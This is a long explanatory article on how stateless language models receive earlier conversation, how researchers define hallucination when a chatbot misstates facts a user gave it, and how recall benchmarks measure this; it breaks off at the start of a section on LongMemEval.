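# Whether language models misremember what users tell them, and what they do with contradictory statements

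## How a stateless model has access to what you said earlier

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, a small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are applications that let users converse with such a model. Users tell them things (a budget, a food allergy, the date of a flight) and expect later answers to reflect what they said and any corrections they have made since. Often the answers do, but sometimes the chatbot gives a date the user has already corrected, a date that belongs to another event, or one that nobody mentioned. Users tend to call all of these errors hallucination, a word commonly used for any fluent, confident statement that neither the model's input nor the facts support.

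A stateless model remembers nothing between replies, so "misremembering" is an odd word for its errors. The user's earlier statement has to reach the model again for each reply, and how it gets there determines which errors are possible.

### Why a conversation leaves no trace in the model

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These normally stay fixed once a company releases the model. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, call current models "largely static after their initial deployment" and compare their condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. A model likewise has only what it learned in training and the text it is currently given. The comparison describes a model's storage well but its behaviour less well, because a chatbot's model can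 receive a word-for-word record of the conversation before every reply, which no patient has.

Providers have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. One set of weights serves many people, so a flight date written into it would be there for all of them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of letting a deployed model learn, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights, and after an update they describe a model that is no longer in use.

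Training a model on new facts can also damage its recall of old ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty invented facts, one after another, including one about a metal that melts in the cold. They then asked it about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training had repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when training had used 24 varied examples per fact. The original model scored 91% when the relevant fact was placed in its input. That score used a more lenient marking scheme, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other two, and results from a model this small may not apply to the largest ones. Still, when a user needs the model to use a fact soon, putting it in the input is easier and more reliable than training the model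 on it.

The founders of the start-up Engram want to change this by training a team's knowledge into a model's weights, a plan they set out in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. The large providers' documentation describes a different arrangement.

### The application sends the conversation again

Engineers call a model stateless when its weights do not change in use and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers whose programs send requests to its models that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, explains in *Using the Messages API* that developers therefore "always send the full conversational history". Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, which covers its programming tool Claude Code, says that the model "doesn't remember anything between requests".

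Suppose a user writes that her flight is on 12 May. The application sends that sentence to the model, along with any standing instructions, and displays the reply. When she writes a second message, the application sends her first message, the model's reply and her second message as one text. The tenth call contains the nine earlier exchanges. The model appears to remember the flight date because it processes the whole conversation again on every call.

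The amount of text grows quickly because each call repeats the conversation so far. Models process text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In one of Anthropic's examples, a greeting to Claude takes 12 input tokens, and a later call that repeats the greeting and Claude's answer, then adds a question, takes 30. If every exchange in a conversation ran to 100 tokens, the fiftieth call would involve about 5,000 tokens, and all fifty calls together would involve more than 127,000.

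The model has no separate record to check the incoming conversation against. Anthropic notes that developers can write the earlier replies in a transcript, so those replies need not come from Claude. A developer could insert a reply that confirms the flight for 21 May, and at the next call it would appear in the conversation like any other reply. Anthropic has recently restricted some editing of this kind. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* for 9 November 2026, the API rejects a request to Claude Fable 5.2 if the developer has altered an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced later in the conversation. This check applies to the request and does not give the model any memory of the original message.

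### Storage and caching do not give the model a memory

All three companies now offer to store the transcript on their own servers so that the application doesn't have to send it. The guide to Google's *Interactions API* gives an example. In the first call, a user says hello and gives his name as Phil. The second call contains only the question of what his name is and an identifier for the first call, which the server uses to fetch the stored exchange. Without the identifier, the model's input would not include his name.

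Each company decides how long to keep the record. Google keeps these exchanges for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, though this limit doesn't apply to responses in a stored conversation. Anthropic introduced a test version of server-side conversations on 2 November 2026, and these expire five minutes after the last request. All these periods apply to a database separate from the model, which is why OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens as input when a developer chains responses together on its servers.

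Caching is easier to mistake for memory, because a cache does hold something the model computed. As the model processes each token, it calculates intermediate results called key-value states. OpenAI explains that these let the model refer back to earlier tokens while it handles new ones. If the next call opens with exactly the same text, the server can reuse the saved states and process only what is new. OpenAI calculates that processing a shared opening across ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with 10 times as much without a cache.

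But the server can recompute all the saved states from the transcript. The entries expire, and a change near the start of the text makes the states after it unusable. According to Microsoft's *Prompt caching* guide, caching has "no impact on the output content" and affects only speed and cost. If a user comes back the next morning, after the cache has expired, she may wait longer for the reply, but her flight date is still in the transcript.

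### The context window and attention

The context is all the text that a model receives in one call: instructions, the earlier conversation, any notes the application adds, and the new message. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that the context and the model's reply can take up together. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest. At 100 tokens an exchange, even the smaller window has room for about 2,000 exchanges, so a chat about a trip fits easily. If a conversation outgrows the window, the application has to drop or condense some of the text, which introduces other errors.

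Having the date in the context does not yet put it in the answer. The model has to connect the question "which day is my flight?" with a few tokens that may lie thousands of tokens back, and the operation that makes the connection is attention. Whenever the model is about to produce a token, it compares the current position with each token in the context and computes a score, s, for each one. A high score means a good match. The model then turns the scores into weights:

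a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_l exp(s_l)

Here a_j is the weight of token j, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the tokens that the model can draw on at that point. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The model multiplies the information attached to each token by that token's weight and adds up the results, so it passes a blend of the tokens' information to the next step of the computation.

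Suppose the user has said 12 May and later 14 May, and only the tokens "12" and "14" matter. If "12" has a score of 2 and "14" a score of 3, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(3) about 20.09, which add up to 27.48. The weight of "12" is 7.39 / 27.48, or 0.27, and the weight of "14" is 0.73. If the score of "14" rises to 5, the weights become 0.05 and 0.95. The weights depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both scores would not change them.

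The older date gets less weight but stays in the calculation, and nothing in the formula marks "12" as out of date. For the model to favour "14", training must have produced scores that reflect the order and meaning of the two statements. A real model runs many such operations in parallel in each of many layers, so a weight of 0.73 in one of them does not mean a 73% chance of the answer "14 May".

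### Where an answer can come from

The model can answer a question about the flight using the transcript, notes the application has added, or trained knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights.

Notes account for most of what users experience as memory from one conversation to another. Claude Code keeps a file of notes from previous sessions. According to Anthropic, the application loads the beginning of that file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into the context of a new session. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT also remembers details about its users. The model reads such notes as text, just as it reads the transcript. They are much shorter than the conversations they come from, and a note written before the flight was moved from 12 May might not include the change.

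The model's trained knowledge contains no record of this user's flight, but it contains enough about how people talk about flights and what dates look like for the model to produce a plausible day in May without any evidence for it.

### Five replies to one question

In one conversation, a user might say that her flight is on 12 May, later say that it has moved to 14 May, and also mention a conference on 16 May. If she then asks which day the flight is, the possible replies fall into five kinds.

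| Reply | Kind | Where the reply comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "14 May" | Current value (correct) | The user's latest statement about the flight |
| "12 May" | Old-value error | The user's earlier statement, which she has since replaced |
| "16 May" | Other-variable error | A true statement about something else |
| "21 May" | Invented value | Nothing in the context |
| "You have not told me" | False denial | A failure to find or use what she said |

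A model that answers "12 May" has found the right event but missed the update. One that answers "16 May" has attached a real date to the wrong event, and the update may have played no part. The answer "21 May" suggests a guess based on training. If the model denies having been told, attention may have failed to pick out the statement. Equally, the application may have cut the statement from the context before the model received it, in which case the denial is accurate for the text the model had. The errors also have different consequences for the user, who would turn up two days early with 12 May but miss the plane with 16 May.

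For these reasons, a test has to count each kind of error separately. Two chatbots might each give the right date in 80 conversations out of 100, with the first answering "12 May" in the remaining 20 and the second answering "21 May". Their accuracy is the same, but their errors differ, and a remedy for one would probably do little for the other. The proportions of different errors also help identify the cause. A model that picked at random among the dates in the context would give "12 May" and "16 May" equally often. If "12 May" turns up far more often than "16 May", the model is finding the flight but failing to account for the change of date.

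Testing whether a model correctly replies "You have not told me" requires a second conversation, in which the user asks for the date of a flight she never mentioned. Any date the model gives there is an error. A test without such conversations will give full marks to a model that always names a date, even when the user hasn't given one.

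## When misremembering counts as hallucination

A user tells a chatbot that she has moved her flight from 12 May to 14 May, and the chatbot later says the flight is on 12 May. She would probably call this a hallucination, and some researchers would agree. Others would say that the model chose the wrong one of two dates in its context, and would reserve the word for a date nobody mentioned, such as 21 May. Both uses are valid, because the term's meaning changed as it passed from one research field to another. Published hallucination rates depend heavily on which meaning the researchers used.

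### From unsupported translations to false statements

In early language research, a hallucination was a translation that had nothing to do with its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces this use to Lee and colleagues, who found in 2019 that altering an input sentence could make a translation system produce unrelated text. A year later, Maynez and colleagues applied the word to any part of a summary that the source document doesn't support, even if that part is true. If an article about a bridge doesn't give its length, a summary that adds the correct length contains a hallucination.

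When someone asks a chatbot who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023, there is no source document to check the answer against, so researchers compare it with the facts instead. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" in this sense in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), to mean "overconfident, plausible falsehoods".

The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one standard but not the other. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because the reply is true.

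Other fields have added meanings. The review *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists more than 120 uses of the term "hallucination". One, from law, covers text that looks accurate but includes false references. Another covers an answer with no fictitious content if the model doesn't disclose that it used a different source from the one the user asked for.

### Contradicting the text and contradicting the world

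Researchers have sorted these meanings into several sets of categories. One pair, intrinsic and extrinsic, became standard with a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one cannot be verified from the source, though it may be true. When the source is the user's messages, "21 May" is intrinsic if she has said that her flight is on 14 May, and extrinsic if she never gave a date. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) instead defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the training data or with reality. The bridge's correct length, which the article doesn't give, is therefore an extrinsic hallucination under Ji and colleagues' definition but not a hallucination of either kind under Cossio's.

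The distinction between faithfulness and factuality is clearer. A faithfulness error contradicts or goes beyond the text the model was working from, and a factuality error contradicts facts about the world. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, divide hallucinations into eleven types under these two headings. One of the faithfulness types is contradiction with the input, which they say often comes from a failure to recall or understand the information provided. Under this scheme, "12 May", "16 May" and "21 May" are all clearly hallucinations.

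An answer can be unfaithful to what the user said and still be true. Suppose the user's latest statement was wrong because she misread an email, and her flight still leaves on 12 May. A model that answers "12 May" contradicts that statement but gives her the right date. A model can only be faithful to what she told it, so a test of its memory has to measure faithfulness, even though she will care more about getting the right date.

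Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, use three categories instead of two:

- An input-conflicting hallucination deviates from what the user supplied. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a text about a friend called Hill, and the model calls him Lucas.
- A context-conflicting hallucination conflicts with something the model itself generated earlier. Their example is an answer about the head of the NBA that begins with Adam Silver and ends with his predecessor, Stern.
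- A fact-conflicting hallucination is inconsistent with world knowledge or cannot be verified by it. A model that names the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal commits one.

A wrong flight date is therefore input-conflicting. It is also context-conflicting if the model has already confirmed 14 May in an earlier reply. The second term is confusing because the user's messages are part of the context too, and some later researchers have taken it to cover them. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) defines a context-conflicting hallucination as one that contradicts information the user provided, so how an annotator classifies the same "12 May" depends on which definition they use.

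### A definition with the assumptions written down

Liu and colleagues argue that all these definitions have the same structure and differ in what they leave unsaid. Their unified definition, first posted in December 2025, has four components:

- The reference world model, W, specifies what is true for the purposes of the task. It consists of a set of possible states of the world (S), a set of possible interaction histories, such as conversations (H), and rules about which combinations are admissible (R).
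- The view function, V, selects the part of that world that is relevant to a given input and available to the model.
- The conflict policy, P, says which source or statement wins when two disagree.
- The truth function, T, takes an input x and a single claim c and returns true, false or unknown.

To apply the definition, an evaluator breaks the model's output y into the separate claims it makes, C(y), and checks each one. The output hallucinates if and only if

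T_{W,P}(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

A single false claim counts as a hallucination, even if the rest of the text is accurate. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news summary that reports a company's revenue correctly but claims that it beat analysts' expectations, when according to the article it had missed them.

The reference world depends on the task and need not be the real world. For a summary it is the source document, for a general question it is the relevant facts, and for a program that operates a website it is the current state of the page. This is how the older definitions fit into the new one. The conflict policy matters most for what users say about themselves, because those statements often contradict each other and there is no outside record to settle which is right.

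### The flight under three policies

In the flight example, the history H is the transcript, and the possible states S are the possible dates of the flight and the conference. We can take the rules R to require that each event has exactly one date and that the flight's date is one the user has given for it. The model can see the whole transcript. The input x is the user's question about which day the flight is, and the reply "12 May" makes one claim, that the flight is on 12 May. We still have to choose a policy.

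If the latest statement takes precedence, the truth function returns "true" for 14 May and "false" for 12 May, so the old-value error is a hallucination. If the first statement takes precedence, these values are reversed, and the model that accepted the user's correction hallucinates. If contradictions stay unresolved, the function returns "unknown" for both dates, and neither answer is a hallucination.

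| Reply | Latest statement wins | First statement wins | Contradictions stay unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 May" | True | False | Unknown |
| "12 May" | False | True | Unknown |
| "16 May" | False | False | False |
| "21 May" | False | False | False |
| "You have not told me" | False | False | False |

The policy makes no difference to the last three replies. It decides the first two completely.

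The choice is easy in this conversation because the user said that the flight had moved, and people who say that expect the new date to count. Keeping the first statement would suit a booking system that locks a date once a customer has entered it. Leaving the contradiction open makes sense if the user wrote 12 May in one message and 14 May in another with no sign that anything had changed, since either could be a typing error. The safest reply would then be that she has given two dates, which is true under all three policies. But the definition doesn't require that reply. If the model confidently states one of the two dates, that doesn't count as a hallucination either, because the definition treats the statement as unknown rather than false.

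That gap is wider when the user has never mentioned the date of her flight. If the transcript is the reference world, the claim that she flies on 21 May is unknown, so the definition does not strictly count it as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues accept a similar result in an example where a model invents a population for the fictional country of Freedonia. Zhang and colleagues instead treat all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting hallucination. To catch the invented date within the unified definition, an evaluator can either use the airline's booking record as the reference world or count the implied claim that the user supplied the date, which is false. Liu and colleagues leave claim extraction to the test designer and list this among the limitations of their framework.

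Suppose the view function leaves out the message about 14 May because the application cut it before calling the model. The message still belongs to the reference world, so "12 May" is false and counts as a hallucination, even though it matches the model's context. A designer could avoid this by defining the reference world as the context alone. Both definitions are legitimate, but the first tests the whole application and the second tests only the model.

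Liu and colleagues concede that conflict policies can be subjective when sources disagree, but argue that existing tests already contain such policies without stating them. They also answer the objection that separate fields manage well enough with separate definitions. A model can improve at summarising faithfully while getting worse at factual questions, they argue, and a shared framework explains this as a difference in the reference world. Their argument for writing the policy down seems to me too modest to dispute.

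The same group built a test along these lines, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated grids, chess positions and records of software work so that a program can determine what is true at every step. In the software part, the model reads a command-line log of up to 60,000 characters and answers questions about it. Of the 529 questions, 187 target what they call stale memory, which means relying on an outdated value when the log contains a newer one. This is the old-value error in another setting, and they count it as hallucination.

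### Counting only invented values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, use a narrower definition. They gave models long lists in which the value of each item kept changing, asked for the first or the latest value, and used a program to sort the wrong answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination only if it appeared nowhere in the list. They called earlier values of the right item "positional errors, not hallucinations", because the model had confused the order of the values but hadn't invented one. Of the 9,753 errors that models made when asked for the latest value, 0.2% were hallucinations by this definition, but 56.3% would be if old values also counted. In *When Context Changes* (2026), 331 of 333 failures returned an old value and none returned an invented one.

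At the other extreme, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, call any output a "procedural hallucination" if it differs from an answer that the prompt unambiguously determines. By that standard, "12 May", "16 May" and the false denial "You have not told me" are all hallucinations.

The best reason for the narrow usage is that invented and outdated dates need different remedies and different checks. A program that searches the transcript for the date in the answer would flag the invented "21 May" but miss the outdated "12 May".

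But a low hallucination rate in the narrow sense can make an unreliable model look reliable. At the hardest level of Chattaraj and Raj's test, models gave the correct latest value about 3% of the time, and hallucination was below 1% of errors. For the user with the flight, a wrong date from the transcript is no better than an invented one, and she has less reason to doubt it because she remembers saying it.

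The broad usage has a drawback too, because "hallucination" can end up meaning just "wrong". Karim and colleagues also apply the word to a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry". Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting hallucination to errors in the model's picture of the world, which excludes bad plans and answers that a model gives confidently because training rewarded confidence. But their formula can't enforce the restriction because it is based only on the model's output. Karim and colleagues found that when a model reported the wrong value, the right one could often still be recovered from its internal state. The formula can't be used to determine whether such a model has a false picture of the world or a correct one that it fails to report.

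For facts that a user has stated, the term "faithfulness error" covers both the old date and the invented one, and avoids the disputed word "hallucination". If researchers count each kind of wrong value separately and state their policy on contradictory statements, readers can calculate a hallucination rate under whichever definition they prefer.

### Confabulation and semantic illusion

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the term hallucination for confident wrong answers and divide these by whether the model could have answered correctly. A model that says "I don't know" is expressing uncertainty, which at least warns the user. To classify an error, they ask the same question again in other words, with different instructions and with different settings for how the model picks its next token, without adding hints. If any variant produces the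 right answer, the original error is a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory.

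Kim and colleagues also audited papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, and four said their own work had done so.

The distinction helps predict whether a detected error can be corrected. Across seven detection methods based on uncertainty, an average of about 30% of the semantic illusions they caught were corrected, compared with 4% of the confabulations. But the labels depend on how the test is run. When the instructions included an invitation to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of wrong answers, and most of them became expressions of uncertainty. Testing more rewordings can also change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the measured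 rate of confabulation is an upper limit.

The wrong flight date alone doesn't show whether an error is a semantic illusion or a confabulation. If the user's update is in the context and a rewording of the question brings out "14 May", the original error was a semantic illusion, whether the model had said "12 May" or "21 May". Confabulation fits better when the user never gave a date, because no rewording can recover it, but even then the label applies only if the model never admits that it doesn't know. Asking for the "latest" date of the flight might well correct an old-value error, but the word "latest" could be a hint, which the test forbids. Kim and colleagues used only trivia and other factual questions that two fairly small models had to answer from trained knowledge, so how their categories would work on a transcript is still an open question.

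### Hallucinations in real conversations

Most of these definitions were developed for artificial tests. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) instead studied conversations in which people used chatbots for their own purposes. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from April to August 2023. The researchers kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, removed toxic ones and those with redacted details such as names, and left out groups of questions that mainly asked for stories or code. They chose 400 of the roughly 25,600 remaining conversations to represent the different topics.

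Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. They agreed moderately on whether a reply contained a hallucination, with a kappa of 0.591 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One annotator then labelled the other 200.

Of the 800 replies, 251 (31.4%) contained hallucinations. Under the categories of Zhang and colleagues, 157 of these were fact-conflicting (62.5%), 85 were input-conflicting (33.9%) and 9 were context-conflicting (3.6%). Questions about mathematics and questions about dates and times had the highest hallucination rates, both 60%.

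None of these figures measures how often chatbots contradict what users have told them. Such errors would naturally count as input-conflicting, but Ren and colleagues used that category more broadly. In their example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and gets a description of the drug instead, which contradicts nothing the user said. When they asked models to sort the hallucinations, they explained "input-conflicting" as not answering the question and "context-conflicting" as the model contradicting itself. A reply that misstated the flight date a user had given would not clearly fit either description.

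If all contradictions of users' statements were counted among the 85 input-conflicting cases, they occurred in at most 10.6% of the replies. The true share was probably much lower, because the category also includes replies that missed the question. This rough upper limit applies only to very short conversations, in which the model had one earlier exchange to remember and the user had little opportunity to change her mind. Removing conversations with redacted names may also have removed some in which people talked about themselves. The models are also old. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, and only 1.25% were with GPT-4.

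Larger collections of chats exist, but they need labelling. Ren and colleagues tested six open models as labellers. The best had an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 64% at deciding whether a reply contained a hallucination. None scored above 22% at recognising the context-conflicting kind.

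## Recalling a fact that was stated once and never contradicted

Suppose a user says once that her flight is on 12 May, mentions a conference on 16 May, and never changes either date. If a model later gives the wrong flight date, a contradiction can't be the cause. The rate of such errors is the baseline for measuring the effect of contradictions. If a model gives the right date in 95% of these conversations but in only 70% of those where the flight date changed, the change can account for at most 25 percentage points of the 30% error rate. Careful experiments on updated facts therefore include a version without the update.

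How well models recall an uncontradicted fact depends heavily on how a test asks for it. The best current models are close to perfect when told what to look for, even in very long texts. Models have done much worse when they had to notice for themselves that something the user said earlier was relevant.

### How a model copies a fact from earlier text

An attention head is one of a model's parallel attention operations. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that fetch facts from earlier text. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated document, asked the model about that sentence, and tracked every head while the model wrote its answer. In one test, they hid the claim that the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

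They counted a token as copied by a head if two things were true: the head gave its highest weight to a token inside the hidden sentence, and that token was the one the model was writing. The retrieval score of head h is then

|g_h ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the hidden sentence's tokens and g_h is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9.

The researchers ran about 600 of these tests on each model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only about 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and roughly half or more scored zero. To find out whether the models depended on these few heads, the researchers disabled the top 50, about 5% of the total. Every model's score on the hidden-sentence test fell below 50%, though the models still wrote fluent English. Disabling 50 random heads lowered scores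 much less.

The models failed in different ways. With only the strongest heads disabled, they tended to recover part of the sentence, such as the sandwich without the park. As the researchers disabled more heads, the models increasingly made up answers, and when they did, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. Models with nothing disabled sometimes gave an irrelevant detail from elsewhere in the document because their retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong passage. In the flight conversation, "21 May" would be a made-up answer and "16 May" a detail from the wrong passage, so the two errors can have different causes inside the model.

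Disabling retrieval heads made little difference when a model answered exam questions directly from trained knowledge, so the damage was specific to using the text. But the models were fairly small and dated from 2023 and 2024. The method also counts only word-for-word copying, so it may miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out.

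### How the date stays attached to the flight

To recall a date correctly, a model has to keep track of which event it belongs to, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024), proposed that a model gives both members of a pair the same internal marker and later retrieves the value with the matching marker. When they swapped the markers, the model's answers swapped too, but they used lists of only two or three pairs.

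Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried longer lists and found three mechanisms working together. Applied to the flight, they would work like this:

- The positional mechanism notes that the flight was, say, the first event mentioned, and fetches the date from the first statement.
- The lexical mechanism fetches whichever date goes with the word "flight".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the token "12".

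To tell these apart, they built pairs of texts for which each mechanism would produce a different answer. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They took the model's internal state from the end of the second text and inserted it while the model was processing the first. If that state means "the second person in the list", the model should answer "jam". If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it points to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

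In lists of 20 groups, position alone determined the answer for groups near the beginning and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms partly made up for this. Answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms clustered around the position that the positional mechanism indicated. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

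This suggests a possible source of other-variable errors. If a user lists twenty appointments in one message, a model could find roughly the right part of the list but take the date of the appointment next to the flight. This is inferred from experiments that altered the model's internal state, so it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary conversations. The lists in those experiments also gave each person only one favourite food, so the experiments didn't test what happens when one flight has two dates.

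### A planted sentence, and one in different words

The simplest test of recall is the "needle in a haystack", which Greg Kamradt popularised in 2023 and Wu and colleagues adapted. A tester inserts one sentence at a chosen depth in a long document and asks the model about it. Models soon became very good at it. Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro gives the model's recall as above 99% in texts of up to a million tokens.

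A high score on this test is a minimum requirement. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the planted sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it, and that the artificial task is a poor guide to real ones. A sentence about sandwiches is easier to spot in a collection of essays about start-ups than the date of a flight is in a conversation full of hotel bookings, train times and conference sessions.

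The question also usually repeats words from the planted sentence, so the model can search for matching words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that overlap. The planted sentence might say that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model has to know from training that the opera house is in Dresden. People often refer back to their own plans in different words too. A user who wrote that she lands in Lisbon on the 12th may later ask when her flight is.

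Without matching words, accuracy fell sharply as texts got longer. GPT-4o, one of the best models in the original test, answered 99.3% of questions correctly in short texts but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the others lost more than half of their short-text score. When the question used words from the planted sentence, accuracy hardly fell at the same lengths. This suggests the models could handle long texts but had trouble recognising a relevant sentence that shared no words with the question.

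Small open models still show the same difference. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Its score on a more conventional question-answering test fell from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. These results are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which are far more capable, but they matter to anyone running an assistant on a laptop.

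Recall also depends on what the rest of the text contains. *UNREAL* (2026) compared two kinds of filler on NoLiMa, always keeping the relevant passage in the context. Passages that a search system had picked as related to the question lowered scores more than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew. A long chat about one trip is closer to the related filler, because nearly everything in it concerns travel and dates. Tests with random filler will therefore tend to overestimate how well a model recalls the flight from such a chat.

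A correct answer might be a lucky guess. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the NoLiMa benchmark so that the model must both answer the question and cite the planted sentence, in contexts of up to a million characters. Few tests of chatbots' recall require this, although it would help users to see which message a date came from.

### Several items that look alike

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) makes recall harder by repeating the same request. The model receives a long, artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. It must then reproduce one particular result, such as "the 2nd poem about tapirs", the example in LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. In the hardest version, the conversation contains eight pieces written in response to the same request. Searching for "tapirs" would find all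 of them, so the model also has to track their order.

Scores on this version have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76% at a million tokens in early 2026, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), which called MRCR the most stringent retrieval test of its kind at the time. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model, the predecessor of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100.0% in conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The paper's table has no scores for Claude or Gemini models, so it doesn't show which company leads.

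Anthropic has published results for a different test, GraphWalks, which fills the context with a long list of connections between points in a network. In one part, the model has to find the points that lead directly to a given point. In another, it has to follow connections outwards over several steps. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 97.5% on the first part and 79.4% on the second, both at a million tokens. Mythos 5 is a close relative of Claude Fable 5, and both have since had successors. The first part is more like recalling a flight date, because the model only has to find connections that appear in the list. The second is more like working out whether the user can get from the airport to her hotel before the conference opens, which requires using several facts in the right order.

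Near-perfect MRCR scores are strong evidence that the best models can locate one item among several similar ones in very long conversations, so the claim that current models can't find things in a long context is out of date. Three details limit how far the scores apply to users' statements. First, the model has to reproduce the assistant's earlier writing, and a whole poem gives it many more tokens to recognise than "12 May" does. Second, the score measures how closely the reply matches the original, so a near miss earns partial credit, whereas a date is either right or wrong. Third, OpenAI reports the best result at any effort setting, and a user who wants a quick answer may not be using that setting.

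### What became of "lost in the middle"

The well-known claim that models overlook whatever is in the middle of a long text comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023). Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right document came first and 63.2% when it came last. When the right document was tenth, it answered 53.8% correctly, slightly fewer than the 56.1% it answered correctly with no documents.

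Later work found the dip in the middle to be less general. Modarressi and colleagues still saw it on NoLiMa's easier questions. On questions that required an extra inference, longer texts lowered accuracy at every position, including near the end, so moving the fact would not have solved the problem. The positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe may partly explain the dip, since it is weakest in the middle of a list.

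Researchers were still trying to remove the effect from small models in November 2026. The Qwen study mentioned above adjusted how the model encodes token positions, based on the question. At 32,000 tokens, this raised the NoLiMa score of Qwen2.5-7B from 17.2% to 29.1% and of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 4.0% to 8.3%. Even with the adjustment, Qwen2.5-7B got about seven in ten questions wrong, so position was only part of the difficulty.

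GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, scored 100.0% on MRCR, so it recalled material from the middle of the context as well as from the beginning or end, at least on that task and up to 512,000 tokens. It probably matters little whether a user of a leading chatbot gives her flight date in her third message or her thirtieth. Someone using a small model can reasonably repeat the date at the end.

### Facts mentioned in passing

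People usually tell a chatbot a fact while asking for something else, as when a user who wants a packing list adds that she flies on the 12th. *LongMemEval* (2024), by Di Wu and colleagues, imitates this. It has 500 questions, each with a history of dated chats between a user and an assistant. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long in the standard version and about 1.5 million in a longer one.

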